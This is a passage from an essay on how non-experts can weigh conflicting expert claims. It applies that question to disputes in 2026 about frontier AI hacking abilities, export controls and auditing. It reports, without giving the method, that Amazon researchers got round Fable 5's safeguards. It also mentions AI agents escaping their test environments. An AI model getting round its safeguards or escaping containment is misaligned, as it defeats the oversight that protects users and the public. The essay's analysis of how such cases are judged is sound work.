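In her scheme, the citizen judges a speaker's expertise, honesty and responsibility. From lowest to highest, the levels of expertise are laypeople, scientists in other fields, researchers active in the field, and the field's leaders. Signs of dishonesty include conflicts of interest, faking data, citing statistics selectively and misrepresenting opponents. Signs of irresponsibility include refusing to share data, avoiding peer review and repeating a claim without answering its refutation. The citizen then checks literature reviews,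 surveys and statements by scientific academies for a consensus among the trustworthy experts.

Anderson tried this on climate change. Opponents of the consensus had a petition with 31,072 signatures. According to the petition's Wikipedia article, only 3,697 signers claimed degrees in atmospheric, environmental or earth sciences, and when Scientific American sampled 30 who claimed doctorates in climate science, it found one active researcher. A reader can follow this without knowing any climate science, but she has to trust Wikipedia and Scientific American, as Levy would point out.

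The scheme fits frontier AI less well. Anderson ranks expertise by doctorates, journal articles and prizes, so a maintainer would not rank higher for knowing curl's code, although she accepts that laypeople's local knowledge can matter. She also counts it against people if they go to the press before making their case to experts. Weil did this with his claim about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, which did not hold up. But Anthropic did much the same with Mythos Preview's exploits, and its claim was borne out, so this test does little to separate true claims from false ones.

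Non-experts can apply her signs of dishonesty more easily, because many of them require only comparing a statement with its source. For instance, anyone who compared Anthropic's announcement with its technical post could see that the count of thousands of flaws was an extrapolation.

A larger difficulty is that Anderson's method depends on consensus, and she advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is one. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, gives the same advice for cases where specialists disagree because a question is new, and adds that a group of non-experts can't break the tie. Grundmann rejects most of Goldman's criteria, which leaves laypeople with little to go on except whether someone belongs to the scientific community and whether its members agree. Specialists may not agree about a frontier model until its successor has replaced it, so a reader who waited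 for consensus might never have an opinion about a current model.

Some apparent disagreements are easier for a non-expert to assess. In 2021 a British committee declined to recommend a Covid vaccine for children aged 12 to 15 because of uncertainty about its safety. Days later the government authorised it, having also considered the harm of disrupted schooling. Watson points out that the two bodies were answering different questions, which a layperson can see without medical training. She can also see that one person may be praising the software exploits an AI model produces while another doubts that criminals need them.

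The philosopher Johnny Brennan thinks Anderson's criteria are harder to use than she suggests. He gives the example of William Happer, a physicist who denies that humans are changing the climate. Brennan regards Happer as a trespasser, but asks how a novice is supposed to know that. Levy replies that the case is harder still, because climate science draws on physics.

Brennan wants novices to examine themselves as they would examine an expert. For example, if METR reports that AI is speeding up research and a reader looks up its funding, she could ask herself whether she would have checked had METR reported the opposite. This takes no knowledge of AI and corrects for selective scrutiny, but it doesn't show how much the funding matters. Brennan called his optimism reserved from the start, and in a reply published by the Social Epistemology Review and Reply Collective, he granted that two critics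 were right to temper it further.

### When a controversy is already over

Knowledge of how people behave can sometimes stand in for technical knowledge. Collins and Evans use the Moon landings as an example. Few people could check the technical evidence, but most can see that a hoax on that scale would have leaked, and that the Soviet Union would have exposed one if it could. Outsiders got similar evidence about HAWK when its designers withdrew their own scheme.

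The sociologist Martin Weinel (2008), in *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts*, builds on Collins and Evans's work to help governments recognise scientific disputes that they can ignore. He proposes four tests:

1. The claim tries to fit with existing science as far as it can.
2. The person who started the dispute has relevant expertise.
3. Somebody has done research that supports the claim.
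4. Experts are still arguing about it.

If a dispute fails any of these, Weinel calls it counterfeit for the purposes of policy. His main example is AZT, a drug used against HIV. In 1994 a trial showed that giving it to pregnant women cut the risk of passing the virus to their babies by about half. Later trials confirmed that it worked, and regulators in many countries, including South Africa, approved it. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki nevertheless told the second chamber of South Africa's parliament that the drug was dangerous according to a large scientific literature, and urged members to read it on the internet.

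Weinel concludes that this controversy fails the second test because Mbeki had no relevant training, had only brief contact with specialists, and stayed in touch only with those who agreed that AZT was too toxic. That seems the wrong reason, since a president with no expertise could still be reporting a real argument between experts. The fourth test gives a better reason. The dissidents whose material Mbeki had apparently read had lost their argument years earlier, and researchers were ignoring them by then. Weinel found only one peer-reviewed paper clearly concluding that AZT's risks outweighed its benefits, and it appeared the month after the speech.

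The dispute lasted until 2003, when courts forced the government to provide the drug. Weinel roughly calculated that a national programme could have prevented 105,000 infections in babies over three years.

In 1999 an outsider could have seen that the argument was over. Mbeki was an outsider and did search, but he missed this because he judged the drug from the papers themselves, which takes a specialist's sense of which papers matter. He would have done better to ask which regulators had licensed it and whether any had changed their minds. But he would have had to trust the regulators, which raises Levy's problem again. Weinel also admits that he chose extreme cases and analysed them in retrospect, when it is easier to see that a controversy is over.

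In 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield told reporters that the combined vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella might cause autism. In their paper, his team described 12 children and stated plainly that they had not proved an association between the vaccine and the children's condition. A journalist who read the paper could have found that statement without understanding the rest.

Weinel doesn't claim that his tests can show which side is right in a genuine controversy. The argument over Mythos Preview in April 2026 was genuine, so the tests would not have settled it. They are more useful against arguments that rely on outdated evidence, such as the claim that the Erdős embarrassment shows AI can't do original mathematics. AI controversies can end within months, so it helps to check the date of each side's evidence.

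Collins attributes the opposite mistake to "citizen skeptics," who see scientists arguing and conclude that nothing is settled. In *Defending Expertise*, a review of Collins's work in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham explains that Collins still leaves room for citizen whistleblowers. Non-specialists could see, for example, that tobacco companies were distorting research by paying for studies that questioned the link between smoking and cancer. Mitcham adds that public scepticism may be both more useful and more dangerous when it concerns engineered systems, which affect people sooner than theoretical physics does, a point that also applies to AI models.

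### Who won the argument?

How well each expert argues is the hardest of Goldman's five sources of evidence for a novice to use, because the novice can't tell whether an argument is sound. Goldman suggested looking for indirect signs, such as which expert keeps rebutting the other's points and how quickly and smoothly the replies come.

People who have practiced debating are more likely to show these signs. Grundmann objects that a quack may show them just as well as a real expert, or better. To count only good objections and correct answers, the novice would need the knowledge she was trying to do without. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to look better than a genuine expert every time, unless the expert has also learned to debate. Answering quickly seems an especially poor sign of expertise in disputes over AI, where a careful answer may require a week of experiments.

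Anderson's idea of "dialogic irrationality" saves part of the criterion. In her example, someone who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils of intermediate species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, with the hind limbs shrinking and the nostrils moving to the top of the head. The denier just repeats the original claim. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that this doesn't answer the palaeontologist. If the denier had said that two of the animals were reptiles, the reply would have been false, but it would have addressed the evidence.

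The test is therefore mainly useful for finding reasons to distrust a speaker. Ignoring a strong objection counts against them, while answering it shows only that they have a reply. Anderson also limits the test to cases where one can verify that the two sides have engaged with each other, since people can't be blamed for ignoring an objection they never saw.

A layperson could have followed the exchange between Fort and Chase Brower over the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort had said that small models found the original flaw. Brower objected, in effect, that a model that flags vulnerable code has shown little if it also flags the repaired version. Fort responded by running Brower's check on more models and publishing the unflattering result.

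A reader who knows nothing about operating systems can still see that Fort answered the objection, even though doing so weakened his own claim. This is a good reason to take his later work seriously, and a reason to stop quoting the first experiment without the correction. It doesn't establish that his scanner matches Mythos Preview, because he could respond well to criticism and still be wrong about the scanner.

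### How well do laypeople choose?

There is little direct evidence on whether non-experts can apply these tests. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, reported that nobody had yet produced a systematic empirical account of how novices choose the experts they trust. They drew instead on the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier's review of research on how people assess messages in general. According to that review, people consider whether a speaker had access to the information, has been right before, has reason to be careful and has the majority on their side. This is close to Goldman's list, so people seem to look at roughly the right things, though they may not judge them correctly.

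People also prefer messages that fit what they already believe. In an experiment by Dan Kahan and colleagues, described by Anderson, participants saw invented authors with excellent academic credentials. When an author called global warming a high risk, 89 per cent of people with egalitarian and communitarian values agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert, compared with 23 per cent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author called the risk low, 51 per cent of the first group and 86 per cent of the second agreed.

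The credentials were the same throughout, so the difference in responses came from the expert's conclusion. People may have good evidence for doubting an expert who contradicts them. But if they stop counting anyone who disagrees with them as an expert, they will never learn from an expert that they are wrong, which is the situation Levy describes. His pessimism can be taken too far, though, since about half of the first group still accepted an expert whose conclusion they presumably disliked.

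In Collins's test of his own knowledge of gravitational waves, the two social scientists who marked the answers couldn't tell the specialists from everyone else. Two markers are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that outsiders do badly when they judge experts by their answers alone. The test doesn't show how the markers would have done with information about each person's experience.

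### Trying the model oneself

A layperson can open a released AI model and give it a task, but she can't experiment on the climate or test a vaccine at home. Levy mentions this as a case where track records are easy to read. He has little hope of understanding how ChatGPT works, but he can see whether it is working. This also weakens his main argument, because someone who watches a model succeed has not had to trust any expert.

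Levy was thinking of failures that anyone would recognise, such as nonsense or no answer. Failures now are often harder to spot. Most of the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl did not describe vulnerabilities, but all of them would have looked plausible to a layperson. A user can often tell that a program runs, but not whether it was the right program to write.

The best tasks for a personal trial are ones the user can check. An accountant can check a tax calculation, and a translator can check a translation. A single clear success shows that this version of the model can do the task, provided it didn't find the answer somewhere. It doesn't show how often the model succeeds.

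Failures are harder to interpret. Suppose a company says that its model completes a task three times in ten, and a user thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this is true and a 50 per cent chance that the model can't do the task at all. She tries the task five times, and the model fails every time. If the claim is true, the probability of five failures in a row is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, so her confidence in the claim should fall to about 14 per cent.

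Suppose she also thinks there is an even chance that her instructions or tools were too poor for any attempt to work. If the claim is true, the probability of five failures is then 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.17), or about 0.58, and her confidence should fall only to 37 per cent. These numbers are invented, but anyone who tries a model casually and concludes that it is useless is probably ignoring the chance that their instructions or tools were at fault.

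Trials also go out of date. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it grows almost sixfold in a year, so someone who tried a model last winter may know very little about this winter's models. Giving the same few tasks to each new model is a better guide to progress than forming a fresh impression each time.

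Non-experts cannot test some claims, including any about a restricted model or a task that the public version refuses. Users also cannot easily tell how much time a model saves them. Trying a model at home does not show what criminals will do with it or whether a bank would stop them.

A non-expert can use a trial to check people who make claims about AI. If a columnist writes that no model can do a certain kind of tax return, and an accountant watches one do it correctly several times, she knows the columnist is wrong without relying on another expert. She then has good reason to doubt what the columnist says about the abilities of current models, but she has learned nothing about whether the columnist is right about other subjects, such as banking.

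## Acting while the experts still disagree

An accountant can try a model on a few tax returns before she decides whether to use it. In April 2026, US Treasury officials had to decide whether to warn banks about a model that hardly anyone outside Anthropic had used, and they couldn't wait for the specialists to agree. Collins and Evans think that public decisions about science and technology are generally like this, because politicians usually have to act before scientists have settled the argument.

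### What is so and what to do

Collins and colleagues divide such decisions into a technical phase, about what is true, and a political phase, about what people want and which of their wishes should come first. For example, whether Mythos Preview could take over a defended network is a technical question, while how much a country should spend to protect its banks from that possibility is a political one. The phases need not happen in order, because they are two aspects of one problem. In the political phase, anyone with a stake in the outcome has a right to a say, and a vote, survey or delegate can represent them. In the technical phase, only relevant experience entitles someone to a say, and an expert can't send a substitute who lacks it.

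The political phase always has priority. Weinel (2015), in *The ‘Science for Policy’ Component of the Studies of Expertise and Experience*, uses this priority to answer critics who call the scheme undemocratic. Citizens help frame the questions that experts work on, and the experts' answers do not determine the policy.

Collins and colleagues allow a government to reject expert advice, but not to pretend that the advice doesn't exist or to misstate what the experts agree on and how strongly they agree. A minister's adviser should therefore report both what experts think and how firm that opinion is. In May 2026, instead of just saying that experts disagreed, the adviser might more usefully have said that specialists who had used Mythos Preview mostly thought it an improvement, that they were divided about its effect on well-defended networks, and that there was very little direct evidence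 on that point.

Collins and colleagues imagine someone suggesting that strong gravitational waves cause cancer in people who live near power lines. Physicists have rejected the evidence for such waves, and a frightening possible harm should not change their minds. But a minister could reasonably take a very unlikely danger more seriously once it involves cancer.

People can also present a political aim as a technical finding. Campaigners stopped the Brent Spar, a North Sea oil installation, from being disposed of at sea, although all sides in the technical debate eventually agreed that sea disposal would have done less ecological damage than disposal on land. Collins and colleagues say that wanting to keep the sea pure is a legitimate aim, but that campaigners should not disguise it as a claim about pollution. Even if Jasanoff and Wynne are right that politics already shapes the technical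 questions, it helps to ask officials which of their reasons are about facts and which are about priorities.

Collins and Evans want their Owls, a group of scientists and social scientists who understand how science works, to tell governments whether a scientific controversy is serious. The statistician Cosma Shalizi is sympathetic, and in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through* he suggests pairing every report by the US National Academy with one by the Owls, but he doubts that anyone can cleanly separate judging a controversy from judging the science. The dispute over Mythos Preview suggests that he is partly right. Anyone could discover that several sceptics relied on Fort's experiment, but it took some technical understanding to see why giving a model the vulnerable function made the task so much easier.

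### When disagreement doesn't matter

Suppose that if a capability claim is true, it will lead to a loss of 100, and that a precaution costing 10 would prevent the whole loss. Without the precaution, the average loss is 100 multiplied by the probability that the claim is true. The precaution is therefore worth taking when:

probability that the claim is true > cost of the precaution ÷ loss it prevents

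The threshold is 10 ÷ 100, or 10 per cent. One expert puts the probability at 20 per cent and another at 70. They disagree strongly about the technology, but both estimates are above the threshold, so both experts should recommend the precaution. An official who spent a month finding out which of them was closer to the truth would still make the same decision.

If the precaution costs 40, the threshold rises to 40 per cent, and the experts' estimates of 20 and 70 per cent fall on opposite sides of it. Better evidence is now worth paying for, and the official can estimate how much. Suppose she considers the two experts equally credible, so her own probability is 45 per cent. Doing nothing would lose 45 on average, so she would take the precaution for 40. If she could first find out which expert's figure to use, she would do nothing at 20 per cent, with an average loss of 20, and take the precaution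 at 70 per cent, at a cost of 40. These average 30, so finding out is worth up to 10.

| | Precaution costs 10 | Precaution costs 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10% | 40% |
| Advice of the expert at 20% | Take it | Don't take it |
| Advice of the expert at 70% | Take it | Take it |
| Value of learning which expert's figure to use | 0 | Up to 10 |
| Value of a test that settles the claim itself | Up to 5.5 | Up to 22 |

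The figure in the last row is larger because she thinks the claim is 55 per cent likely to be false, and in that case a conclusive test would spare her the cost of the precaution. A cheap, quick test can be worth running even when the experts agree on what to do.

The threshold also depends on how well the precaution works. If the cheaper precaution prevented only half the loss, its threshold would double to 20 per cent, and the more sceptical expert would see no advantage either way in taking it.

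Experts who disagree about a claim may still agree on a precaution that the government can reverse. Suppose the precaution costing 40 can start with a short pause costing 5, during which somebody runs a conclusive test. The government then pays the remaining 35 only if the claim is true. For the expert at 20 per cent, the pause costs 5 + (0.2 × 35), or 12 on average, which is better than the 20 from doing nothing. For the expert at 70 per cent, it costs 29.5, which is better than the 40 from taking the full precaution at once. Both should recommend the pause. This works only if the loss won't happen during the pause, somebody runs the test, and the government lifts the restriction if the claim proves false. Some decisions can't start with a pause, because a company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers but can't recall one that people have already downloaded.

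Acting at a low threshold will produce many false alarms. If a government takes the cheap precaution whenever the probability is 20 per cent, the claim will prove false four times out of five, even if that estimate is accurate. False alarms make people less willing to respond to the next warning. If that adds a cost of 15 whenever the claim is false, the threshold for the cheap precaution rises from 10 per cent to about 22 per cent, and the more sceptical expert should now oppose it.

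Some precautions are also worth taking almost regardless of who is right. Shalizi, writing about economists' poor forecasts, suggests designing policies that don't rely on predictions. In its first report on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute recommended regular security updates, strict control over who can access systems, and comprehensive logging. An organisation that followed this advice would have been safer from ordinary criminals even if the claims about the model had been baseless.

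### Warning the banks

The April meetings with banks took little effort to arrange. Bloomberg reported that many of the American chief executives were already in Washington for an industry event when Bessent and Powell summoned them. The Bank of Canada met the country's main lenders that Friday, and the Bank of England was planning a similar discussion.

As far as is publicly known, these officials relied mainly on Anthropic. That was weak support for a claim that the model could break into banks, but a meeting is worth holding even if such a claim is quite unlikely to be true. Bankers could then have their own staff look for weaknesses, which they needed to do anyway.

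By May, according to Reuters, IT staff were working to fix scores of weaknesses in banks' systems. Isaac Evans of Semgrep complained of "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". Part of the gap may be a difference in thresholds. Evans was asking what the evidence showed about attacks in the field, while a central banker was asking whether the risk justified a meeting, so they could have reacted differently even if they had given the same probability.

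### Withdrawing two models

The export-control order in June was much more disruptive. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which shared an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to provide restricted information about cyberattacks, according to media reports collected in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026). The next day, the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals, including its own employees, access to either model. The company couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it switched off both models for everyone. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes to do so.

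Everyone accepted that Amazon had found something, but they disagreed about whether it was a "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, and how much it helped an attacker. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had acted reluctantly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said officials had given it only "verbal evidence" of a narrow technique, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

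Katie Moussouris, head of the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read Amazon's findings and wrote in a post, "It's not a jailbreak" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *‘It’s not a jailbreak’*). She thought the prompts produced what defenders need. Her opinion deserved more weight than most because she had the right expertise and had seen the disputed document. But Anthropic had chosen to show it to her, and might have chosen someone it expected to agree.

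The best evidence came later, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company gave the tasks in Amazon's report to older and weaker models, including some from competitors, and many found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon had got Fable 5 to write code that exploited one of them, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If this is right, Amazon's result was very little evidence about whether the technique gave access to the model's most dangerous abilities, because a model without those abilities could have produced the same result.

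Anthropic obviously wanted this answer, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison, since the other models were available. Anthropic also wrote that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". That is weaker support, because it is Anthropic's description of CAISI's opinion.

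The government therefore seems to have relied mainly on Amazon's researchers, whose findings reached senior officials through the company's chief executive. The researchers had tested the model themselves, which gave them much better grounds for judging it than most commentators had. But Amazon both sells access to Anthropic's models and builds competing ones, so its commercial interests lay partly with Anthropic and partly against it. Officials may also have known more than the researchers told them. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group was already using the technique, though it could not establish what evidence they had. An ongoing attack would have been a good reason to act quickly, and Moussouris could not have learned of it from Amazon's paper.

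Judging by the public evidence, the order was a precaution with major downsides and an uncertain benefit, and better evidence is most valuable in such cases. Anthropic said that hundreds of millions of people were using the model. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had used it. The order prevented only the harm that attackers could have done with Fable 5 but not with an older model. Running Amazon's prompts on the older models first would have directly tested whether Fable 5 added such a risk, and would probably have taken days at most.

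The order was at least reversible. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests than before.

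Other effects may last longer. Politicians in France and Britain took the episode as proof that their countries depended too much on American AI. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that developers might become less willing to tell the government about possible weaknesses. If he is right, the order made it harder for officials to get good evidence the next time.

The administration did not have to prove that Fable 5 was dangerous before acting. It could have said that the evidence was thin, that it considered the possible harm severe, and that it would review the order within two weeks. Sacks said that a "highly credible" partner had found a jailbreak. The public could infer from this that the order had expert opinion behind it, but not how firm that opinion was or whether other experts shared it.

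### A framework nobody can read

Ten days before the export controls, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set out a calmer procedure. It directed agencies to develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use them to decide which systems counted as "covered frontier models". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly did not authorise a compulsory licence.

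Thirty days of early access is a fairly light precaution, and it gives officials time to gather evidence before they decide on a more burdensome one. The precaution relies on the judgment of the NSA's director, in consultation with other officials. The agency has plenty of people who know about hacking, but because the tests are secret, outsiders can't check whether they measure the right thing. If the tests were published, developers could train models on them and attackers could learn from them. But outsiders still can't tell a delay that the tests justify from one that the White House wants for other reasons.

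The arrangement may not be very voluntary in practice. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that after the action against Anthropic, no developer could feel free to refuse. The Center is a left-leaning think tank and a frequent critic of the president, though it allows that the action may have been legitimate. The James Madison Institute, which favours free markets, similarly worries that an administration could extract concessions from companies waiting for approval. Their agreement adds some credibility to the concern, because the two organisations usually have different reasons for their positions.

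Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "almost vibes-based system", PYMNTS reported. The White House reportedly finished its AI framework in August but did not publish it. On 9 September, advocacy organisations asked the president to release it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

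### Who could supply better evidence?

There are at least four ways to get better testimony about a model before the next such decision. The table compares them.

| | Access | Independence | Competence | Are results public? | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Government institutes** | Often early, but developers can refuse | No product to sell, but they answer to politicians | High at the AI Security Institute; hard to judge when tests are secret | Yes in Britain; American hacking tests are classified | Models outgrow the tests |
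| **Auditors under the White House accord** | Not yet known | The company hires them | Not yet known | Not yet known | None yet, because the work has not begun |
| **Developers' own reports** | Complete | None | High | Whatever the developer chooses | Anthropic's August report understated how much its research had sped up |
| **Joint studies by opponents** | Whatever the better-informed side shares | Each side watches the other | Combines both sides' skills | Usually, if they agree on it beforehand | Opponents can finish as far apart as they began |

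The AI Security Institute's first report on Mythos Preview is a good example of what a government body can do. It described the model's successes and also its failure on a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which represents an attack on industrial equipment. It warned readers not to make too much of this failure, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the machinery. It also disclosed that the model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker with a larger budget might do better. It is a good sign that readers could use these details to argue that the model is more or less capable.

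Even good institutes have trouble keeping up with the models. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*) that his company's agents had beaten every public hacking benchmark within four weeks. He thought testers were "very far away" from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment. Armadin sells its own testing, but the institute's experience with its longest tasks supports his view.

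Outside auditors are the newest option. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "Super Intelligence" being the administration's name for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms for companies as "police yourselves". The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

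On 3 December the companies and the government's AI task force set deadlines for four of the accord's goals. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the accord as nonbinding. The companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the standards for internal controls are due in January. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has settled what the auditors should check against.

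A financial auditor can lose work by reporting bad news about the company that hired it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in 2001, while also earning large consulting fees from it. Public bodies could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor or requiring it to publish its findings. Even an honest audit may not help with capability claims, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without finding out what the model can do. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest existing example of an outside check on such a claim, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence.

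Developers' reports remain indispensable because nobody else can describe a model's training or its unreleased predecessors. Anthropic's post about the June order was useful mainly because it named the models being compared, so others could repeat the comparison. But developers decide when to report and what to leave out. After a series of incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". He called for compulsory reporting of incidents and powers to investigate serious ones. Compulsory reports would still be the developer's account, but developers would find it much harder to keep quiet about a failure.

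In a joint study, people who disagree design a test together and say beforehand what result would change their minds, which makes it harder for either side to complain that the test was unfair. Kahneman and Klein worked this way in their paper on intuition and agreed on conditions for trusting expert intuition. A similar attempt on AI risk went less well. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group put the probability at 20 per cent and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. They looked for events in the next few years that would bring their views closer, but one of the best they found would have closed only about a twentieth of the gap, and neither group changed its view much.

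The method should work better for narrower claims, which a test can settle in weeks. Amazon and Anthropic, whose researchers had disagreed in June, reviewed Amazon's findings together with the government. They then began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a technique adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily people can discover it. If the companies had agreed on the first criterion before June, Amazon's researchers would have had a reason to try their prompts on older models before their chief executive called the White House. But these companies all have products to protect, so governments will need someone else to check where the companies set the severity levels.

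The central question about Mythos Preview in April was whether it was much better than cheaper models at finding flaws. Nobody ran a joint study to answer it, though one would have been fairly simple to design. Anthropic and Fort could have chosen several programs that neither had scanned, given each system the same budget, and asked the programs' maintainers to judge the reports without knowing which system had produced them. Both sides would have had to publish their predictions first and count their false alarms. Anthropic would also have had to give Fort's team some access, or let a third party run the model. The study would not have tested performance against defended networks, and either side might have explained away a bad result. But it would have provided the direct comparison that six commentators had tried to get from one experiment.
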